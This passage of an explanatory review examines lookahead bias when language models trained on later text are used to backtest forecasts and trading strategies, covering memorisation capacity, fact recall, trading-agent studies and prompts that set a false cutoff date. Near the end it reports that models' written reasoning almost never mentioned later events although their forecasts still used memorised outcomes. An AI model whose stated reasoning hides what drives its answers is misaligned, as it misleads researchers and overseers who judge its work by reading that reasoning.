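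On real text the models again memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they stored less about each passage and more about patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues conclude that modern models train on far too much text for anyone to tell reliably from a model's error whether an average passage was in the training data. That agrees with the top row of the Hubble table. But they carefully removed duplicates from their data, so the conclusion does not cover an event that thousands of articles report.

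Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store using facts instead of random tokens. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. Excluding the name, each person's facts amount to about 47.6 bits. From the model's error on only the words that carried these facts, they calculated the minimum number of bits the weights must contain. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

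They also found that irrelevant training text can reduce how many facts a model stores. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts it saw 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful document, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits are compatible because storing facts that a model can use to answer questions differs from recording random tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Both estimates come from models much smaller than commercial ones, so applying them to larger models assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

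Take the daily closing values of the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2023. There are about 8,500 of them, all below 5,000. Counted in hundredths of a point, each is a whole number below 500,000 and fits in 19 bits, because 2¹⁹ = 524,288. The whole series therefore needs at most

8,500 × 19 = 161,500 bits, or about 20 kilobytes.

An 8-billion-parameter model could hold vastly more:

| Assumed capacity per parameter | Total capacity | Share the index would occupy |
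|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (random tokens) | 3.6 gigabytes | 1 part in 178,000 |
| 2 bits (facts, 1,000 exposures) | 2 gigabytes | 1 part in 99,000 |
| 1 bit (facts, 100 exposures) | 1 gigabyte | 1 part in 50,000 |
| 0.05 bits (100 exposures, mostly junk text) | 50 megabytes | 1 part in 2,500 |

Even on the most pessimistic assumption, 34 years of closing values would take up 0.04% of the available room. Whether a particular model has memorised them depends on how often they appeared in its training data, which this calculation does not measure. A yes-or-no outcome takes even less room, at most one bit once the prompt has supplied the question, so a million such answers would take at most 125 kilobytes.

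### How a model recalls a fact

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers modify. Most layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions using several units called heads, each with its own weights. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers act as memories that pair keys with values. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, gives the formula as

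FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector at one position and K and V are tables of weights. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how well the two match. The function f suppresses low scores. Each remaining score then multiplies the matching row of V, the value, and the layer adds the results to the vector.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with an idealised example. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward weights respond to the combined names and add associated facts, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". If the prompt asks for his sport, attention heads in later layers carry "basketball" from that position to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Geva and other colleagues described this last step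 in 2023.

Later work has kept the general account but weakened the claim that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers, and their models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After only 100 exposures, the removal cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to help models learn facts quickly, but attention weights can store them too.

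Many facts also depend on a date. The correct continuation of "the president of South Korea was" differs between 1999 and 2009, and a model has to use the year to choose between two names stored in its weights. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of the network that do this. They disabled connections one at a time and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. In three small chat models they found a few attention heads that mattered for dated facts but not for timeless ones. These heads responded to both "In 2004" and "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

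The researchers then switched these heads off. In Llama 2 7B, the average probability of the right answer to dated questions fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, and in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, from 35.4% to 26.0%. The model often chose a name from the wrong year instead. Results on timeless facts changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the heads help match facts to years, but the models kept most of their ability to answer dated questions without them. The researchers also did not find separate storage for each year, since most of the feed-forward layers involved were used for both dated and timeless facts.

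A date in a prompt is one of several cues that affect what the model recalls. It can make the name associated with 2004 more probable than the name associated with 2009, but both names remain in the weights.

### Why there is no single record to delete

If memorised content occupied its own part of the network, one could remove that part and keep the rest. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues came fairly close to doing this for memorised wording in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Their method uses curvature, which describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.

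Weight directions that many texts rely on have high curvature on average. A direction that matters for one memorised passage may have very high curvature for that passage but little for nearly everything else, so its average is low. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from feed-forward weights in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, then tested the edited model on passages the original had recited almost without fail. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for passages from the training data, and to 16.1% for a separate set of historical quotations.

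They then compared the altered model with the original on other tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Memorised wording and memorised facts are therefore largely separate. A change that destroyed nearly all recitation left at least three-quarters of the factual performance on most of these tests, and a backtest depends on the facts. But accuracy on who runs which company dropped by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Common facts probably share more of their weights with other content, which would make the most widely reported outcomes the hardest to remove in this way.

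The directions that Merullo and colleagues removed were evidently used for arithmetic as well as for storing quotations. In one problem, the altered model wrote out the same correct steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

A model can also retrieve a single fact through different parts of its network. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces the shortest sequences of computation that lead from a name in the prompt to the correct answer. Several sequences worked equally well for the same fact, although they differed in length and ran through different regions of the network. No single layer or block of layers was responsible. Disabling one sequence may therefore leave another that gives the same answer.

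Different prompts can also reveal the same outcome. Someone could learn of Finland's accession by asking about it directly, or by asking how many members NATO had at the end of 2023 or how long NATO's land border with Russia was. Training on articles about each of these subjects changes the weights. To remove the outcome completely, a developer would have to change all the resulting associations without damaging what the same weights contribute to other answers.

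## When knowledge of the future distorts work on past data

Lookahead bias is much older than language models, and it usually comes from a mistake in the data. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives a recent example. US companies often announce their results just after the stock market closes at 16:00. If a researcher matches news to prices by calendar date, the backtest can trade on a 16:05 headline at the 16:00 price, which the news had not yet affected. Wang tested this on 2026 data with a simple rule of buying after good earnings news and betting on a fall after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only from the next opening price.

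A careful researcher can fix lookahead bias in the data, because every headline has a time of publication. A language model can introduce the bias even when those times are right, because its training included later text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this lookahead bias "in the function rather than the data", where the function is the model that turns the input into an answer. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls it parametric look-ahead bias and points out that an audit of the data cannot find it.

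### Safe and unsafe tasks

For some tasks the later training makes no difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues define these by comparing θ(I_t), the weights of a model trained only up to time t, with θ(I_all), the weights of the full model. Let δ(Q, θ) be the answer that a model with weights θ scores highest on task Q. A task Q_t, set at time t, is future-invariant if

δ(Q_t, θ(I_t)) = δ(Q_t, θ(I_all)).

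Whether a question is future-invariant depends on what counts as its answer. If knowledge of the future raises a model's probability of an event from 0.70 to 0.95, the model answers "yes" both times, so the yes-or-no question would be future-invariant even though the probability forecast is not.

Since researchers rarely have the model with weights θ(I_t), Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer might change if the analyst knew what happened after t. If it plausibly might, they treat the task as unsafe. They sort common tasks as follows:

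| Probably safe on old documents | Unsafe on old documents |
|---|---|
| Extracting names, dates and reported figures | Picking out "important" or "relevant" information |
| Counting words, finding sentence boundaries | Scoring sentiment or tone |
| Identifying the language or parts of speech | Listing risks, concerns or uncertainties |
| | Making forecasts or stating expectations |
| | Judging which documents are economically similar |

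Even extracting a name can go wrong. Asked to name the company in a 2015 article about Facebook, a model could conceivably answer "Meta", a name the company adopted in 2021. But the right answer is in the text, so a researcher can catch such errors by checking a sample of the answers against the articles.

Knowledge of later events can affect which risks a model lists from a 2007 earnings call, even though the executives mentioned the risks themselves. They may have mentioned a dozen concerns, and the model has to choose which ones to list. Someone who knows about the 2008 financial crisis would probably include a passing remark about mortgage funding and might leave out a longer passage about steel prices. Asking the model to copy every sentence that contains the word "risk" would be much safer, but it would be a cruder measure.

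Distortion from later knowledge is hard to detect when a model scores the tone of an old article. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that a model trained only up to 2007 might label a 2007 article about housing "optimistic", while a model that has read about the crash might label it "negative". A reader could defend either label, so checking the article would not reveal the problem. A study that used the second model's labels to predict house prices would then find that negative coverage came before the fall, although the labels were negative because the model knew about the crash.

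### How an outcome reaches the weights

Suppose a researcher asks, as of January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of the year. What happens during 2023 decides the answer. It also leads people to write about job losses, company closures and interest rates, and some of this text enters the training data. Zhang and Stadie call it bridge data, because it connects later events to the forecast:

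later events → outcome

later events → later text → weights → forecast

Searching the training data for the question, a common check for other kinds of benchmark, offers little protection because the question need not appear there.

A model doesn't have to remember the outcome fully to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value h towards the outcome y, which is 0 or 1:

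p = (1 − w)h + wy

Here w is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model simply recalls the outcome. Leakage lowers the Brier score from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)², a fractional reduction of w(2 − w). At w = 0.5, the reduction is 75%. For example, if the honest forecast is 0.70 and the event happens, this amount of leakage raises the forecast to 0.85 and cuts the score from 0.09 to 0.0225.

The gain is largest when the outcome was a surprise. With an honest forecast of 0.10, the same half-memory cuts the score from 0.81 to about 0.20. The formula leaves out misleading memories, which surely exist, but it explains why a faint memory of an outcome can distort a backtest so much.

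Later events can also influence which old documents a model is trained on. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, imagine a collection of old financial news that covers only companies still in business years later. Small companies are more likely than large ones to close after a bad quarter, so the small companies in the collection are unusually successful. A model trained on it would overestimate small companies' prospects, even if every article had the right date.

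### What models recall about the economy

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much economic data GPT-4o had memorised. They used a version from August 2024 with a training cutoff of October 2023, gave it the name of a series and a date, and asked for the value. The table shows the average size of its errors:

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
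| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

The later period contains only 17 monthly figures for unemployment and inflation and six quarterly ones for GDP, so those averages are rough. The share indices have around 300 answers each, and the contrast in their results is hard to explain without memorisation.

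However, small errors do not always indicate memory. When the researchers also supplied the index's previous two closing values, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and only 0.64% after it. Anyone can get that close by repeating the previous day's value, because the index rarely moves much in a day. A researcher who looked only at the average errors could easily have missed that GPT-4o got the direction of the move right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff but 54.4% after it.

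Recall also depends on the size of the company. The researchers divided US stocks into five groups by market value and asked for prices at the end of each month. These are the results for January 2014 to September 2023:

| Companies | Average error | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 15.2% | 48.6% |
| Second | 10.2% | 58.6% |
| Third | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| Fourth | 4.8% | 69.2% |
| Largest fifth | 3.2% | 79.5% |

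This fits the finding that models memorise what many documents repeat. It also means that, in a backtest on these companies, lookahead bias could make the model seem good at analysing large firms and poor at analysing small ones, when its training data just contained more about how the large ones turned out.

Recall varied widely among the largest companies. The average error was 0.37% for Meta, which listed in 2012, and 36% for Apple over the period since 1990. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest this is because older prices make up a smaller part of the training data. Share splits may be another reason. Apple has split its shares several times, so an old price could reasonably be given either as quoted on the day or as adjusted for later splits. Meta had not split its shares by the end of the test.

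In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, ran similar tests on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model with a cutoff of April 2024. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The model reproduced the broad ups and downs of US GDP growth but missed many of the quarterly swings, and it did better on inflation, which is smoother. It was less accurate about the distant past and about the last few quarters before its cutoff, probably because people had not yet written much about those quarters.

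One might hope that such a blurred memory would do less harm. Crane and colleagues found that the blur itself can contain information about the future. They asked for GDP growth in a given quarter, told the model to use only data up to that quarter, and calculated two numbers:

recall error = actual growth this quarter − growth the model recalled

surprise = actual growth next quarter − growth that professional forecasters had expected

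Suppose the economy grew by 2% this quarter and 5% the next, when forecasters had expected 2% again. The next quarter's growth is a surprise of 3 points that nobody could easily have predicted. A model that mixes up neighbouring quarters might recall this quarter's growth as 3%, an error of −1 point (actual minus recalled). Over many quarters, the errors would be related to the surprises.

Crane and colleagues found such a relationship, even after they allowed for current growth and the professional forecast. Skill could explain how the model predicted the surprises, but not why it recalled the current quarter wrongly in the same pattern, so the researchers think it was averaging past and future values despite the instruction.

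The same model was also imprecise about when figures became public. It could date most releases to within a couple of days, but on a given day it sometimes treated a figure as available before its release, or an outdated figure as the latest.

### Tests with unpredictable events

When a model forecasts well, it may have memorised the outcome or it may be good at forecasting. Sarkar and Vafa get around this by choosing things that no one could have forecast. They write an outcome as

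Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best prediction anyone could make from the information available at the time, and ε is the rest. An honest forecast cannot be correlated with ε, so any correlation is lookahead bias.

Researchers gave Llama 2-70B, whose training data includes text from as late as 2023, the opening remarks from each of 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time of the call. In 6.8% of the answers, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist until February 2020.

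That count misses the less obvious cases. Sarkar and Vafa therefore repeated the exercise with calls from late 2018 and risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers and in 8.0% of the answers about 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the list raised the figures to 19.7% and 26.6%. A company could reasonably have worried about its supply chain in 2019, so no single answer mentioning it would look suspicious. In a study of whether these risk lists predicted share prices in 2020, the extra mentions would look like foresight.

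Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. The model read biographies of the two leading candidates and named the more likely winner. In races decided by 0.5% to 2%, which researchers commonly treat as unpredictable, it was right 70–80% of the time. The test assumes that the biographies do not reveal the result. A biography edited after election day might mention the winner's seat in Congress, which would be ordinary lookahead bias in the data.

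As with extraction tests, a negative result proves little, because a model can use later information without writing a telltale word such as "COVID-19".

### Trading results that fade

The practical damage is easiest to measure in finance, where developers have built many trading agents, programs that regularly give a language model prices and news and carry out the trades it chooses. Developers have reported very large profits for some of these agents in backtests.

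*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agents on GPT-4o in two periods, mid-2021 and the second half of 2024. GPT-4o's training cutoff lies between them, and the market rose by about 13–14% in both. The agents' total returns were 50–72% lower in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free investment by how much the return fluctuates, were 51–62% lower.

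Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, made a similar comparison with other models and five large technology stocks. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy earned above or below the return from simply holding the five stocks:

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Agent using Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
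| Agent using Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Trading at random | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |

Benhenda attributes the agents' decline to memory. But random trading, which uses no memory, also did about 10 points worse in the later period, so the market may have caused some of the decline. Agents using three commercial models with an effective cutoff of January 2020, before both periods, changed by at most 1.3 points. This supports the memory explanation, although the agent using the smallest of these models stayed so close to the return from holding the stocks that it had little excess return to lose. The test covered only two six-month periods and five stocks, which is too little data to settle the question.

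Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their background knowledge was fresher for events soon after the cutoff. The same effect could make trading results worse after a cutoff, so a drop in a before-and-after comparison may not be due to memorisation alone.

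*Profit Mirage* also describes an experiment that avoids much of this problem by changing what the model has learned while keeping the test period the same. The researchers trained two small models further on financial data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested their predictions for the first half of 2022, a period the training data covered. The extra training raised accuracy from 51.6% to 72.2% for a Qwen model and from 54.7% to 76.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. On data from outside the training set, the accuracy of both models fell by about a fifth.

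Impressive backtests can also fail for reasons other than memorisation. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, re-ran an agent called FinMem, whose developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In the re-run, it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with a smaller version of that model. When the researchers extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, most of the advantages claimed for such agents disappeared. They attribute the earlier results to short test periods and hand-picked stocks. GPT-4o's training data cover nearly all of those two decades, so training on data about a period evidently does not guarantee a profit from trading in it.

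Lookahead bias may also distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their returns. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios for 2010–2020 and again for 2025. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. This is some reason to trust the earlier results when choosing a model, but not when estimating what it will earn.

### Newer models

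Most of these results come from GPT-4o and other models that are now well behind the best. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received a month's US economic data, as published at the time, and made predictions about the market. Jia compared the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, with the share in 36 months from calm years. The models received the same data twice, once with the date and once without it.

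Adding the date widened the gap between crisis months and calm months in all six 2026 models and in four of the five 2025 models. It had no clear effect in any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Two models from the developer Qwen are similar in design and size, but the date widened the gap by 23.7 percentage points in the 2026 model and by 6.3 points in the 2025 model. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

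Jia then gave the data false dates, five and a half years from the true ones. The models' pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the true one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. The models were drawing on what they had learned about the period. Not all of that is lookahead bias, since an analyst in October 2008 also knew there was a crisis. The experiment does not separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later.

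Wang tested memory more directly, by asking models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022 without giving them any data. The table shows how well the models' answers ranked the actual moves, where 0 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Rank correlation for 2022 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 |

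For periods after its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Luna's correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 could also be due to chance.

Yet this memory did not seem to help the models trade. Wang ran agents through 2020, 2022 and 2026 with real names and dates, and again with both disguised. With the real names, returns averaged 1.3 percentage points higher, and the agents mostly held more stock. In a separate forecasting test, GPT-5.6 Luna did no better when it knew which companies it was looking at. None of the 91 runs earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained.

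Returns over a single year of trading are noisy, so one run would have needed an advantage of roughly 14% a year to count as significant. Memory could have added several percentage points without producing a significant result. Wang's result is still useful evidence against the idea that a model will exploit everything it remembers. Jia found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled market moves up to its stated cutoff but did not change its predictions when given the date.

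The two studies of newer models can be reconciled because they tested different tasks. Jia measured whether a date changes a model's answers about famous crises, and Wang measured whether names and dates improve its weekly choices among 56 stocks. Remembering that 2008 was a bad year is enough to change a model's answer about that crisis, but it would hardly help the model choose between two drug companies' stocks in a given week. Because the effect of memory depends heavily on the task, Wang recommends measuring what a model recalls about the test period and reporting it next to the returns.

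## Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a date

The easiest way to try to prevent lookahead bias in a backtest is to add a cutoff instruction to the prompt, such as "use only information available before 1 January 2023". A researcher can do this with any commercial model, without access to the weights. Li and colleagues call the intended result simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never trained on the outcome.

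### What the instruction would have to do

An instruction adds tokens to the prompt. Like any other tokens, they change the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and so the probabilities of the possible answers. For some questions, this is enough to get an answer that fits the date. If the question is who the president is, for example, the year in the prompt helps the model choose between the names in its weights.

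Forecasting also requires a model to ignore facts that depend on later events. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the Kodak test, give an example in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* They ask a model with a cutoff of 2018 in which year the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, but in 2018 the right answer was 2020. The instruction mentions neither the pandemic nor the delay. To follow it, the model would have to recognise that the pandemic began after 2018, work out that "2021" depends on it, and answer from what remains, such as the published schedule.

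This is one of the easiest cases, because thousands of documents record what people expected in 2018 and the event's official name was Tokyo 2020. Usually nobody wrote down the earlier expectation. A model asked to predict a restaurant chain's 2020 sales, for example, would have to set aside both the pandemic and whatever it learned from later articles about which chains had good managers, too much debt or a delivery service that worked. Nobody has a list of these effects to include in the instruction, which gives only a date.

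A model may retain some record of when it learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to distinguish subjects learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy. But this record reflects the order of training, which doesn't show how old a document is when the corpus is in random order. To tell when an event happened, a model has to rely on dates in the text, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues suspect that some failures occur because part of the training data has no dates.

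A cutoff instruction also works only if the model can apply a date correctly. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested this with events whose years the model had already given correctly. GPT-4.1 put every pair of events in the right order, but only 45% of lists of five and 10% of lists of ten. It never ordered a list of 20 or more perfectly, though it usually came close. When it first had to select the items that met a condition, such as presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, most failures came from the selection. GPT-5 made no errors on either task at medium or high reasoning effort, so chronology is probably no longer the main obstacle. However, these tests gave the model a list of items, and a cutoff instruction does not.

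A prompt that changes what a model says may barely change what the model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play characters from the past, including Darwin in 1882. The model stayed in character in every identity check. The researchers then used a truth probe, a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, to test false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an "aether". The prompt lowered the scores less for these claims than for falsehoods Darwin would have rejected, but the researchers found little change overall in what the model represented as true. They concede that the probe may be detecting something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in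 text.

### A false cutoff for economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a false cutoff of December 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They tried putting the cutoff in the system message, which the developer sets for the whole conversation, in the user message, which contains the question, and in both. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it falls on the same side of 2.5% as actual growth.

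| Position of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Answers, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and user messages | 97.59% | 69.23% | 13 | 38 |
| System message only | 97.59% | 98.00% | 50 | 1 |
| User message only | 98.80% | 66.67% | 18 | 32 |

The 98% figure in the paper's introduction shows that one form of the instruction had practically no effect. The other two forms did have an effect. With the instruction in the user message, GPT-4o refused to answer most questions about the later years, and its accuracy on the rest fell to about two-thirds (nine of 13). That score could easily be luck, since coin flips would do at least that well about 13% of the time. The average error for the later years was about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.05 when the instruction was only in the system message.

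With both messages, GPT-4o refused to answer for three-quarters of the later period. This is partial compliance, but it is not much use in a backtest, which needs forecasts. The instruction also made the model worse at recalling figures it was allowed to use. Its average error for 1990–2010 was 0.27 points with both messages and 0.11 with the system message alone.

The user message worked much less well for share prices. In another test, each question asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's closing value on a certain day and told it to use no knowledge from after the day before. The direction of the move is again a better test than the size of the error. GPT-4o got the direction right 69.6% of the time with the instruction and 80.6% without it, while a forecaster without hindsight would struggle to do much better than 50%. With a fixed cutoff at the end of 2015, GPT-4o got the direction right 97.3%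 of the time for 2009–2015 and 98.1% for 2016–2023, the years after the cutoff.

### Direct questions and indirect effects

Gao, Zhang and colleagues studied when such instructions work. They put together 1,667 questions of three kinds and used them to test DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with two wordings of the instruction.

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
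| Words that changed meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | 70.0% |
| Events affected by a later cause | When are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

The researchers conclude that instructions to ignore information work fairly well when a question asks about that information directly, but badly when it only influences the answer. That would be a problem for backtests, because most forecasting questions involve the information only indirectly.

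For the first and third kinds, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction changed its choice. For changed words, the researchers compared the model's definition with the old and new meanings and counted any relative shift towards the old one as a success, however small, so the 70% is generous. The 19.2% may be too harsh, because a model that already gave the older answer without the instruction had nothing to change and could not succeed.

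In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused the questions but kept only those that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the causal questions, compared with 14% in the earlier study. But its success on the factual questions fell from 86% to 65%, which the stricter selection cannot explain. Causal questions were still harder for all three models in the new study, but by a much smaller margin. The percentages clearly depend a lot on the choice of questions, so it would be a mistake to quote 19.2% as a property of language models.

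Asai and colleagues also tried to improve the instruction. In one version, the model first restates its cutoff in a short sentence. In another, it first recalls relevant facts available at the cutoff, with their years. They compared these recall-based prompts with two common ways of prompting a model to reason. The table shows how often each model picked the correct past answer to a causal question, which is a stricter test than whether it changed its answer.

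| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With a request to plan, then solve | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| With the cutoff restated | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With dated facts recalled | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With the cutoff restated, then facts recalled | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

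The improvement takes only a few extra words. It probably occurs because a model predicts each token from all the preceding text, including what it has just written. A sentence about the cutoff just before the answer makes a compliant answer more probable, and a fact from the permitted period may do the same. But the best prompt still left between 30% and 41% of the answers wrong.

When GPT-4o restated its cutoff, it changed its answer 77% of the time but gave the correct past answer only 65% of the time. About one in six of the changed answers were therefore wrong, and counting every change as a success would have missed these errors.

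In a second test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 wars, battles and other events since 1201 had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before each event. The model had dated every event correctly without a cutoff. It gave the right answer, "no", 72% of the time with the instruction alone and 89.5% of the time with both kinds of recall. The instruction alone worked slightly better when the cutoff was further from the event. Because "no" is always right, a program that denied everything would score 100%. The test therefore measures whether a model will deny a fact it can recall, not the judgement about an uncertain future that a backtest needs.

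### Forecasts with clean reasoning

Li and colleagues measured probabilities, as a backtest does. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions dated from before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the other outcomes came after the latest. The instruction always set the cutoff at 1 January 2023. The researchers then calculated

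gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions.

The instruction removed 48% of the gap. If it had worked and the two sets were equally difficult, the gap would have been close to zero. The instruction did best on business questions, where it removed 91% of the gap and left 0.010. On politics and geopolitics it removed 33% and left 0.111, perhaps because newspapers and websites cover elections and wars heavily.

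One objection is that the later questions may have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues took forecasts that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks of each question. The Brier scores of these forecasts were nearly the same, at 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. This does not fully answer the objection, because a model that really judged everything from 1 January 2023 would be looking at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. It ought to do worse on the later ones even with perfect compliance.

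Another check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, they did about equally well, at 0.23 and 0.21. This is the study's best evidence that outcomes in the weights still affected the forecasts. Some of the remaining difference may come from fresher background knowledge, because comparing questions from before and after a cutoff also picks up recency, as Zhang and Stadie stress.

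The most worrying finding for researchers is that the gap remained even though the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step under the cutoff instruction, and used GPT-4o to look for references to anything later. It found none in 98.8% of the answers from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and none in 98.2% of those from the other models. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o in 94% of a sample of 36. The gap was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. Anyone who read the reasoning to decide which forecasts to trust would have accepted nearly all of them.

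One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. Nothing in this reasoning breaks the instruction to ignore later information. A sensible person might also have lowered the estimate to 4%, so we can't tell from the text whether the drop came from judgement or from memorised information.

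Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasoning into single claims, looked up when each claim could first have been known, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. With only a date instruction, claims from after the date accounted for 5.2% of this influence in Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% in Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% in Claude Sonnet 4. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, where they could not have remembered anything, the figures were 0.2–0.6%, so the method rarely raises false alarms. The low figures are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that most of the reasoning looks clean, but the method can only count what a model writes down. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about such checks, and uses only models whose cutoffs came before all its test questions.

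### Whether reasoning helps

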